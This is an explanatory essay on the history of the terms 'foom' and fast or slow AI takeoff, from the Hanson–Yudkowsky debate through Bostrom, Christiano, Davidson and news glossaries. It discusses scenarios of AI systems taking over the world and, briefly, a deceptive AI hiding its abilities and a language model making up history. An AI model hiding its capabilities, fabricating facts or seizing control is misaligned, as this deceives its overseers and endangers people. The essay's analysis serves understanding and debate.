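ds/dt = h · e,

where s is the research done so far, h is the amount of computing hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Better software raises e, so the same machines then support a larger research staff. Once emulated engineers cost less than human ones, the leading project could rent hardware and put millions of them to work on improving emulations. If it had enough hardware, he argued, each improvement would add so many researchers that the process would outrun diminishing returns.

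Hanson thought this overlooked opportunity cost. An owner who uses an emulation in-house gives up the rent it could earn, so using it that way is not really cheap. Companies that supply themselves do not usually outgrow everyone else. Shulman answered that selling the technology would give away the secret, while a project that kept the secret could get far more from each dollar of research than its rivals.

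Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on leaks. Using his own numbers, a leading project that was a year ahead and could double its output every month by itself would be 4,096 times its original size by the time its rivals began growing at the same rate. His conclusion therefore requires that the faster growth happen across an economy of many firms that buy from and learn from one another, and that no project can grow that quickly alone. Hanson did believe this, but it is an additional claim that the growth modes don't establish.

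Yudkowsky thought that advances in AI would leak to others much less than advances in earlier technology had. If an AI found a better algorithm for thinking, people could not install it in their own brains. Hanson asked why other AIs would not soon acquire it, which may be the most important question in the debate. The answer depends on how similar the AIs are, how well their owners guard them and how long copying takes. In 2008 no AI was capable enough to test any of this.

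Early in the debate, Hanson asked how likely it was that a single AI written by programmers would change suddenly, and without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the probability at less than 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10 percent. That guess may be low, since Yudkowsky wrote two weeks later that a fast, local increase in ability was "likely". Yudkowsky also wrote that most critics of the scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

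### No year for AGI

Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's view of takeoff specifies when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's whole account could expect takeoff to begin in 2020 or 2095. In his summary of 18 November, Hanson wrote that the two seemed to agree that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century.

Hanson thought that current trends suggested brain emulation in about two to six decades, and he took seriously the opinion of many older AI researchers that success with ordinary programming was many decades away. He twice described Yudkowsky as expecting AI soon, once adding "in the next few decades", and asked for the analysis behind this view. Yudkowsky didn't argue for a date in the exchanges that followed. He wrote that when he was younger, he used to extrapolate Moore's law to predict when hardware would match the brain. He stopped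 after deciding that the amount of hardware needed depended on the design of the mind, and from then on he preferred predictions without numbers.

This separates timeline from takeoff speed, a distinction Hanson had already noticed in June. He observed that Yudkowsky had not argued for any AGI date that conflicted with Hanson's estimate of when the next growth mode would begin, so journalists had no rival forecasts of the year to report.

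### Where "foom" came from

The earliest known use of "foom" for this idea seems to be in the title of a post by Hanson, "AI Go Foom". Others have dated the original blog post to 19 November 2008. That date fits, because the post opens with a passage from Hanson's summary of 18 November, and Hanson complains that it had not prompted a response. The collected volume's date of 10 November, two days before "Fund UberTool?", therefore can't be right.

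Hanson was summarising Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it. A machine that can rewrite its own code improves faster than a human can, and gets faster as it gets smarter, so it might go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world "in a few days". Hanson did not use "foom" again in the text. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment below that he would put his thesis differently, and that the curve for a self-improving AI would be either flat or "FOOM". In another comment, on a post Hanson published on 19 November, Yudkowsky described the origin of life as "Life Go FOOM".

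The safest claim is that "foom" was in use on the blog by 19 November 2008 and that both men took it up at once. Hanson didn't necessarily coin it, since he was describing somebody else's view and may have borrowed a word that Yudkowsky already used in conversation.

"Foom" imitates the sound of something igniting or shooting upwards, like "whoosh" or "boom". Hanson and Yudkowsky both used it that way. An AI would "go foom", and in a dialogue of 23 November one of Yudkowsky's characters exclaims "FOOM!" after explaining how quickly brains will progress. The word is not an acronym, but Yudkowsky's habit of writing it in capitals made it look like one. A reader of LessWrong's wiki page on the debate, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, asked what the letters stood for, and some later writers supplied an expansion.

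The meaning of "foom" was loose from the beginning. Hanson called his post about brain emulations "Emulations Go Foom", although it doesn't describe anyone taking over the world. In the comments, Yudkowsky joked that a slow enough foom was "indistinguishable from an investment opportunity", and Hanson then suggested that most fooms might be slow. By 1 December, Yudkowsky had a narrower meaning in mind, an increase in ability that was both fast and confined to one place. Later writers mostly adopted this meaning.

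### The argument after 2008

In February 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. New York is enormously valuable, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have got a great many details right over time, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. Yudkowsky's earlier posts contain a possible answer, since he believed human and chimpanzee brains had a similar layout but differed greatly in what they could do.

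The two debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, on what LessWrong describes as the same themes. The motion was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued that they would, again citing the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that modest changes to a mind's design can have huge effects. Hanson replied that much of the human advantage came from language and culture, which let people accumulate one another's innovations. On that reading, the gap is better evidence for the power of sharing than for what one brilliant mind could do alone.

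Hanson restated his doubts in 2014, after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and that economic growth would speed up greatly as a result. But he still could not accept that one project, with a tiny share of the world's resources, would go within weeks from weaker than a single person to taking over. He argued that "intelligence" is an average over many abilities, so a machine would have to improve at almost everything at once. Yudkowsky had already replied in 2008 that evolution produced a general ability to think, which people then applied to everything from farming to physics, and that a better version of that ability might also improve performance at many tasks together.

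The argument resumed in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour because a fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game without studying any human games, and DeepMind hadn't needed to trade with a whole economy of specialised Go programs. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task with fixed rules, and that large, sudden gains on single tasks were not unusual. He thought a single innovation would support Yudkowsky's side only if it brought similar gains across a very wide range of tasks. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beyond the best humans in days, but it didn't redesign its own learning method, so it is at most indirect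 evidence about self-improvement.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the 2008 debate has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists, but Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. This seriously weakens his scenario for how machine intelligence would arrive, but it does less to weaken his argument about leaks, which applies to any technology that competitors can copy. Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in 2018 without relying on emulations.

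## 2009 to 2024, how researchers defined fast and slow takeoff

In 2008 Yudkowsky meant "weeks or hours" by "fast", while Hanson, the sceptic, expected an economy that doubled every month. Over the next fifteen years three researchers defined "fast" and "slow" more exactly, but by different measures. Nick Bostrom used calendar time, Paul Christiano used world economic output, and Tom Davidson used the share of human work that AI could do. A three-year takeoff is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale but could be "slow" or "fast" on Christiano's.

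### Bostrom's three bands

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave up the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. He used "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" instead.

In Bostrom's fourth chapter, takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. That is a much higher finishing line than a machine that outdoes the best individual humans, so Bostrom's clock runs longer than one that stops at the usual definition of superintelligence. He sorted takeoffs into three bands according to how long they last, and described what people would have time to do in each:

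| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different policies in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, but not develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared beforehand |

There is a gap between days and months. Vinge's hard takeoff of a few hundred hours, or about two weeks, falls into it.

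Bostrom thought the slow band improbable. "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive", he wrote, while admitting that nothing of the kind had ever happened outside myth and religion. "Explosive" here covers both the fast and moderate bands, a range from minutes to years, so a reader who came away expecting superintelligence overnight had remembered only the fast end of the prediction. The book's imagery makes that easy to do. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, nobody need notice anything unusual before "the game is already lost", and he compared AI progress to a train that would probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station.

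Bostrom's chapter first separates the length of takeoff from the wait before it starts, and its main diagram marks them as two stretches of the same time axis. He had already made fun of predicted arrival dates in his first chapter, where he observed that the expected date of human-level AI had receded by about one year per year since the 1940s. He thought forecasters liked to predict things twenty years ahead because that is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for several breakthroughs to happen first, and he added that it may also be about as long as a forecaster has left before retiring.

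### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom analysed the speed of takeoff with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so a system with low recalcitrance improves a lot with little effort. Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative", since there are no agreed units for these quantities.

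As an example with invented units, suppose a machine at human level scores 100, its engineers supply 20 units of effort a year, and its recalcitrance is 2. It gains 20 / 2 = 10 points a year and reaches 200 in ten years. Now suppose the machine takes over the engineering and supplies as many units of effort a year as its own score. At first it gains points at a rate of 100 / 2 = 50 a year, and that rate rises with the score. The score doubles about every 17 months, so after about 14 years it has doubled ten times and is roughly a thousand times where it started.

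Bostrom used "the crossover" to mean the point where a system begins to supply most of the effort for its own improvement. After it, effort rises in proportion to ability, and if recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead doubles every time the score doubles, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty. The machine then keeps gaining 50 points a year, and the same thousandfold rise takes about 2,000 years. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on what happens to recalcitrance above human level. It also depends on how quickly the machine works, and Bostrom thought that ability might double in seconds in some scenarios.

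Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance at this stage. Programmers might be missing a single insight, and finding it might take their machine from below human level to far above it. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could buy much more hardware once it had proved useful. People may also misjudge the remaining distance. Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's remark that we picture a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although they are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees.

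In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, laid out the chapter's argument in ten steps and wrote that she didn't think it held. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that a project would reach the crossover within minutes to years. Feedback stays weak until a project produces most of what it relies on, as Yudkowsky had argued about Engelbart's tools in 2008. Grace estimated that a 10 percent faster search engine would speed up Google's next improvement by only 0.05 percent.

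She also questioned how much a sudden increase in funding would help. Spending on renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little sign of it in the measures of progress she checked. She acknowledged that this was only one example.

A commenter on the post asked why a machine that could read extremely fast wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The objection has held up particularly well, because developers have since trained language models on enormous quantities of internet text while the models were still far below human level at most tasks. Reading is therefore unlikely to provide the late, sudden boost that Bostrom imagined. His point about hardware is less affected, because a company can still run many more copies of a model after it becomes useful.

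### What reviewers kept

Newspaper reviewers of Bostrom's book in 2014 discussed whether and when AI would surpass human intelligence. The Guardian's reviewer recalled that hopes of this happening soon had first collapsed in the 1960s, but thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The Economist found the book valuable even if the prospect of creating a second intelligent species "seems remote". Neither remark concerns the length of takeoff, which Bostrom discusses in his fourth chapter. An academic review the following year did address takeoff speed, reporting that Bostrom did not exclude a slow takeoff but wanted readers to take a fast or moderate one seriously.

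*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that argues against a fast takeoff, gives Bostrom's first premise as "Superintelligence is coming soon". It then accepts that superhuman AI is quite likely "even if it takes decades or a century", which is much longer than "soon" usually means. The essay discusses takeoff speed separately from arrival date, so it does not confuse the two. But anyone who skimmed the headings would have seen a claim about dates that Bostrom had carefully avoided.

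### Slow takeoff at 19 percent a year

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration, and proposed an economic test to tell them apart. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. If the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this test alongside Bostrom's bands.

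An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in *n* years when (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1.

| Output doubles in | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Estimates of the present growth rate differ, and Hanson's figure of 15 years per doubling would mean 4.7 percent a year. Either way, a "slow" takeoff includes four years in which the world economy grows several times faster than it does now. Over four years, growth at 2.8 percent would add about $12 trillion to a $100 trillion economy, while Christiano's four-year doubling would add $100 trillion. That doubling would come before the year in which output doubles again.

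Christiano's "slow" takeoff would probably fall into Bostrom's moderate band. He expected AI that could produce growth of about 50 percent a year to come years, not decades, before AI that could produce 100 percent. One commenter on the LessWrong post about the word "slow" remembered people recommending Christiano's view as the sensible alternative to Yudkowsky's science fiction. The commenter would point out that Christiano had described his slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution lasted 150 years, such a takeoff would last 18 months. Another commenter thought Christiano meant a longer period, perhaps five to ten years.

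*A slow takeoff might still look fast* demonstrates how abrupt such a takeoff could feel. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
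| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and even modest growth in human output would carry it past double. This counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though annual growth rises from an ordinary rate in year 1 to 50 percent in year 4. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead of tripling, a one-year doubling would come before a four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. In this simple model, the border between slow and fast is roughly a tripling of AI output per year.

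World output may also be the wrong measure. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the most important point is when people lose the ability to steer events, which could happen well before growth picks up. He compared this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really accelerate until about 1850. He preferred to judge how slow a takeoff was by conditions before control was lost, such as whether smaller accidents had given warning and whether many projects had capable AI. His criteria are closer to what people worry about than output is, but they are much harder to measure.

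### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the 2018 essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky commented on it passage by passage, and then the two talked directly. The blogger Scott Alexander later summarised this and related exchanges in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano argued mainly that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an AI that transforms the world should already be extremely valuable, so companies would have strong reasons to make and sell it. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He accepted that self-improvement would eventually produce runaway growth, but doubted that it would start without visible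 precursors.

Yudkowsky thought some inventions have no useful worse version. The Wright brothers didn't enlarge a plane that nearly flew, and there was no slightly weaker atomic bomb the year before Hiroshima. His favourite case was again the evolution of humans. Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. AI researchers might likewise enlarge their models several times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that could take over the world.

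Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could fail to appear for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies would leave such an easy gain untouched, and AI developers search for easy gains all the time. Yudkowsky agreed that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, but he did not think this showed that progress would be gradual.

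Yudkowsky was more confident in his 2008 argument that progress would not keep its old pace once machines did the research. His 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the example of chip designers who thought a million times faster. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and a proportional speed-up would cut the time needed to double a chip's power from eighteen months to about 47 seconds. Alexander adds that other inputs would become the limit at such speeds. Chip factories are an obvious example. The argument doesn't establish how fast the machines would go, and Davidson read the paper as giving no reason to expect a takeoff over weeks rather than years.

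Yudkowsky also doubted that economic figures would show dangerous AI approaching, because regulators might keep useful systems off the market for years and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities. Even steady progress can produce uneven results. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. The jump from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the jump from 66 to 200 completely changes society within a year.

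For these reasons Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". This is about as close as a specialist comes to forecasting an overnight catastrophe, but the three seconds are how long people take to die, not how long the AI took to become capable of killing them.

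Christiano seems to have had the stronger case in the exchange about chimpanzees, and Alexander came away thinking the analogy deserves little weight. Yudkowsky's doubts about output are harder to answer, since they would hold even if AI ability rose smoothly. Their views were also closer than the labels suggest, because Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

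Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by what AI could do if people used it, rather than by economic output. Takeoff runs from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies required.

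Davidson admitted that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach a 5 percent threshold, while by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labour, so AI at the 20 percent threshold could do work worth about $10 trillion a year.

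He then treated takeoff as a journey, dividing distance by speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a twofold improvement in algorithms counts the same as twice as many chips. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do everything would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20 percent. That is four factors of ten, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. The speed depends on spending, chips and algorithms. His estimate of the duration changed as he added detail:

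1. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half a factor of ten per year, so four factors take eight years.
2. A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to about twelve years.
3. Once the model includes AI that automates part of AI research and of the wider economy, the estimate drops to about five years.
4. Running the model many times with different plausible inputs gives a median of about three years.

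The spread around three years is wide. After adjusting the results by eye, Davidson gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than about four months and a 10 percent chance that it would last more than twenty years.

Bostrom's measure of takeoff starts at about the point where Davidson's ends. Davidson thought that going from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. So the same forecast gives a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's measure and under one year by something like Bostrom's.

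Davidson's model shows that takeoff could be quick without a sudden jump. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though it rises gradually at every point. The model can't show that a sudden jump is unlikely, because it assumes that ability improves continuously with research effort.

Davidson also distinguished what AI could do from what people would let it do. He guessed that if AI remained under human control, deploying it across nearly the whole economy would take around ten years because of ordinary delays, political resistance and caution. Christiano's test could therefore show a much slower takeoff than Davidson's measure for the same AI systems.

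### Why a gradual takeoff could bring AGI sooner

A slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AGI requires 100 units of research progress and human researchers produce 5 units a year. If AI doesn't help them until the very end, they finish in year 20. But if AI becomes good enough to double their pace once they have 40 units, they reach that point in year 8 and finish the remaining 60 units in year 14. The takeoff, measured from useful AI to AGI, is slower, but AGI arrives six years earlier. In practice, useful AI would also attract money and people, which would bring AGI even sooner.

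This works only if AGI is equally difficult in both cases. Doubling the difficulty reverses the result:

| Research needed for AGI | AI starts to help at | AGI arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 40 units | Year 14 | 6 years |
| 100 units | 100 units | Year 20 | Almost zero |
| 200 units | 40 units | Year 24 | 16 years |

With 100 units to go, the slower takeoff brings AGI earlier. Between the first and last rows, though, the slower takeoff goes with a later date, because AGI is harder to build in that case. This probably explains much of the disagreement about whether a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner or later. Cotra expects a slower takeoff to go with a longer wait, which makes sense if people differ mainly about how hard AGI is to build. If they agree about that but differ about how useful the intermediate systems will be, it makes sense to claim that smooth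 progress brings AGI sooner.

Davidson's model contains both effects. When he held the difficulty of building AGI constant, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by about three years. But when AGI was easier to build, takeoff was faster, partly because there was less progress left to make, and partly because developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips and could quickly use more.

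In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky had objected that it was disingenuous to associate slow takeoff with earlier effects when people who believed in slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. He may have been right about what they expected, but that doesn't refute the argument, because they may have thought AGI was harder to build than he did.

### Smooth, sharp, gradual, sudden

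"Slow" is an awkward word to use with policymakers if a "slow" takeoff can bring superintelligence sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* attributes part of the confusion to Christiano's influence, since he happened to expect both smoother progress and longer timelines. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard". Other writers have proposed "gradual" and "sudden" for the same reason, and suggested discussing takeoff "dynamics" instead of speeds.

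One reader of the post proposed "exponential" and "explosive" because "smooth" sounds pleasant. Another thought that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" suggest ordinary people will have time to notice and respond, when even a gradual takeoff might look abrupt to them. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" are more exact, but the post's author did not expect anyone to keep using words that long.

A more basic problem is that "smooth" describes the shape of progress, while many people want to know how long takeoff will last, and a smooth takeoff can be very short. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would name the duration directly, but they sound almost the same as "long timelines" and "short timelines", so they could easily revive the confusion they were meant to remove. Another proposal was to ask whether takeoff would be "concentrated" in one project or "distributed" among many, on the grounds that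 this is often why people care about speed. That question is much closer to what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about, but it is separate from duration.

One commenter objected to every pair of words on the list because a choice between two labels conveys very little information, and "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to estimate the time between two specified events, such as when senior government officials grasp what is coming and when AI systems could take over the world if they tried. Someone else suggested including the unit of time in the name, as in "months-long takeoff" or "decades-long takeoff". These terms are clumsier than "fast", but much harder to mistake for a claim about when takeoff will happen.

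## 2023 and 2024, the terms reach news glossaries and interviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months news organisations were explaining AI vocabulary to general readers. In May 2023 the business news channel CNBC published a glossary with an entry for "fast takeoff", also called "hard takeoff". According to CNBC, the phrase means that once somebody has built AGI, it is too late to save humanity.

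### An outcome in place of a duration

Vinge's few hundred hours, Bostrom's minutes to days and Christiano's doublings of world output all measure speed. CNBC's definition is a prediction that people will lose, with no length of time and no mention of machines getting better.

CNBC's definition wrongly excludes some fast takeoffs and includes some slow ones. Suppose human-level AI arrives in January 2060 and superintelligence in July, and the superintelligence follows its instructions and cures most diseases. Most people in the field would call that a fast takeoff, but CNBC's definition would not. Now suppose instead that the takeoff lasts 20 years, but in the first year governments and companies hand over so much to AI systems that they can never take it back. CNBC's definition would call this a fast takeoff because it was too late almost from the start.

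The idea recognisably comes from Bostrom, who had written that in a fast takeoff the game might be lost before anybody noticed anything unusual. If takeoff lasts only hours, people have to rely on precautions they took beforehand, and if those are bad, it is too late by the time AGI exists. CNBC repeated the conclusion without the assumptions that takeoff is very short and that the precautions fail.

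Beneath the definition, CNBC illustrated the phrase with a sentence from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The sentence leaves open both when the first AGI will arrive and how quickly more powerful systems will follow. It is a better definition than CNBC's because it specifies where takeoff starts and roughly where it ends, and treats speed and date as separate unknowns. It also makes no sense if "fast" has CNBC's meaning, since Altman would then be writing that the passage from AGI to its successors might be slow or might be too late for humanity.

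A reader who trusted the definition over the example would also have missed the distinction between the arrival of AGI and what follows. If everything is settled once AGI exists, it hardly matters whether superintelligence comes within a week or after twenty years.

### CNET's long-lived entry

CNET, a technology news site, used wording very similar to CNBC's in its own glossary, but under "foom". An early edition, reproduced in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Glossary 41 AI Terms that Everyone Should Know*, lists "fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" as other names for foom and describes it as the concept that if someone builds an AGI, "it might already be too late to save humanity". The wording is so close that CNET's writer probably worked from CNBC's entry or from something both writers had read.

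The word "might" is CNET's, and it makes the claim more reasonable but the definition worse. Many people who expect AI to improve slowly also think that building AGI might be a fatal mistake, so they would all count as believers in foom under CNET's definition.

CNET kept revising the glossary. beSpacific's *ChatGPT Glossary*, a notice on a research blog, credits CNET with an edition of 53 terms, and copies on other sites preserve several more. These copies show when each edition was online rather than when CNET published it, so their order is approximate:

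| Terms in the edition | Copy | "Foom" entry |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Undated repost | Might already be too late |
| 50 | April 2025 | Present, with the same opening |
| 61 | January 2026 | Might already be too late |
| 54 | June 2026 | Present, with the same opening |

CNET edited the text around the "foom" entry in its ChatGPT glossary. In *ChatGPT Glossary 42 AI Terms That Everyone Should Know*, which had grown to 50 terms despite its title, the entry just before "foom" covers ethical considerations and mentions "data usage". The 61-term *ChatGPT Glossary* changes this to "data use", but its definition of foom matches the 41-term edition word for word. The 54-term *ChatGPT Glossary* omits the entry on ethical considerations but includes "foom". Whoever changed "usage" to "use" had at least looked at that part of the page, so the definition probably survived because nobody at CNET thought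 it was wrong.

Other glossaries avoided the problem. Axios' *All the AI terms you need to know*, from November 2023, has 28 entries and doesn't include takeoff, foom, singularity or intelligence explosion. It does define existential risk, as the danger that a powerful AI system might threaten humanity's future through malfunction, unintended consequences or alignment failures (failures to make an AI's goals match people's). This definition covers the fear in CNBC's without implying anything about speed.

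The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, later put "hard take-off", "intelligence explosion" and "foom" in one entry. It describes an AI becoming able to improve its own intelligence, which sets off a cascade from human-level to "god-like" intelligence. This avoids CNBC's mistake and is much closer to what Good and Yudkowsky meant, since it includes the mechanism and both ends of the process and leaves open whether people survive. But the entry calls all this a "hypothetical moment", so a reader could easily take the start of the takeoff, when an AI becomes able to improve itself, for the whole thing. That is close to the other mistake, in which superintelligence appears overnight.

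### Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery

CNBC's glossary also listed "foom" as another way to say "hard takeoff". It described the word as onomatopoeia and added that blog posts and essays had explained it as an acronym for "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery". The expansion is therefore older than May 2023, but CNBC didn't identify the posts, and it is unclear who thought of it first.

The expansion "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery" was almost certainly invented after the word, since Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" as a noise in 2008. Still, it describes what they were arguing about fairly well. "Fast onset" refers to speed, and "overwhelming mastery" to the level an AI reaches. It leaves out only that one system gets there by improving itself. Anyone who learned the word from this false acronym would have understood it better than someone who learned it from CNET's definition.

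The Listener credits Yudkowsky with coining "FOOM", although the earliest known use is Hanson's. *Anti-FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word. In the comments, someone had asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, about the word's history. Another commenter warned that GPT-4 was "making things up", saying that the word was older than the book involved and that it wasn't certain Yudkowsky had coined it.

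The post criticized "foom" as a cute private name and a poor choice for a serious public subject. One person replied that a silly name need not hold a cause back, citing "woke" as a slightly silly word that activists had used to gather a large coalition. But those activists used "woke" to name something they opposed, and "foom" has been useful to its opponents in much the same way.

### Altman's case for early and slow

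Many people outside the field first encountered timelines and takeoff speeds together in OpenAI's essay. Altman preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff. He thought a gradual transition would let people see what AI systems were like, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. He wanted OpenAI to release increasingly powerful systems along the way, so there would be fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

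In the essay, he wrote that progress after the first AGI might continue at the pace of the past decade for a long time, but that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. He added that even a transition with a slow start would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages", so on his account a slow takeoff could still end up looking like a fast one.

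*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt by two people outside OpenAI, who weren't fully convinced themselves, to reconstruct the best case for preferring an early takeoff. They concede that if takeoff were equally likely to be slow whenever it began, a later one would be better, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The case for an early takeoff therefore depends on a slow one being more likely if AGI comes soon.

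They give two main reasons for thinking so. The first is coordination. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading AI companies, all Western, and most accepted that AI was dangerous. Training a leading model also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. A small group like that might be more likely than a larger, more varied one to agree to slow down at a critical point, as Altman's essay proposed. This reason gets weaker with every new competitor, so it applied to the situation in 2023 and not to early AGI in general.

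The second is OpenAI's point that an early AGI would leave less of a compute overhang, or spare computing power. If developers discover how to build AGI when their largest training runs already use half the world's suitable chips, they can only double the scale before they have to wait for factories to make more. If the largest runs use a thousandth of the chips at that point, developers can increase the scale a thousandfold as soon as they can pay for it, and AGI might become far more capable within months. On this view, rushing now uses up the spare computing power that would make a later takeoff abrupt.

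Even if both reasons are right, an earlier AGI leaves less time to prepare. The reply in the reconstruction is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can run safety experiments on very powerful systems once they exist, and governments mostly regulate what they can already see.

One commenter on the post put rough numbers on this tradeoff. If developers pause for six months, chips continue to improve but algorithms don't. If the two matter about equally, half of the missed progress is recovered as soon as work resumes, and the next stage takes three months less. A pause then gains six months now and loses three months later, so it is worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, which would make the pause a net loss. Neither number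 is well supported, but settling the question would require estimating both quantities.

Another reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. What a company can choose is whether to hurry, and whether hurrying helps depends on what kind of world it is in. The reader imagined two:

- Takeoff is going to be fast and AI is hard to make safe. Humanity's chance of survival is 0 percent if the company hurries and 1 percent if it doesn't.
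- Spare computing power and money largely determine the speed, and safety is merely tricky. The chance of survival is 50 percent if the company hurries and 5 percent if it doesn't.

If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent with holding back, so the reader favoured hurrying. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the disputed claim that hurrying raises survival in the second world from 5 to 50 percent. If hurrying raised it only to 6 percent, both averages would be 3 percent.

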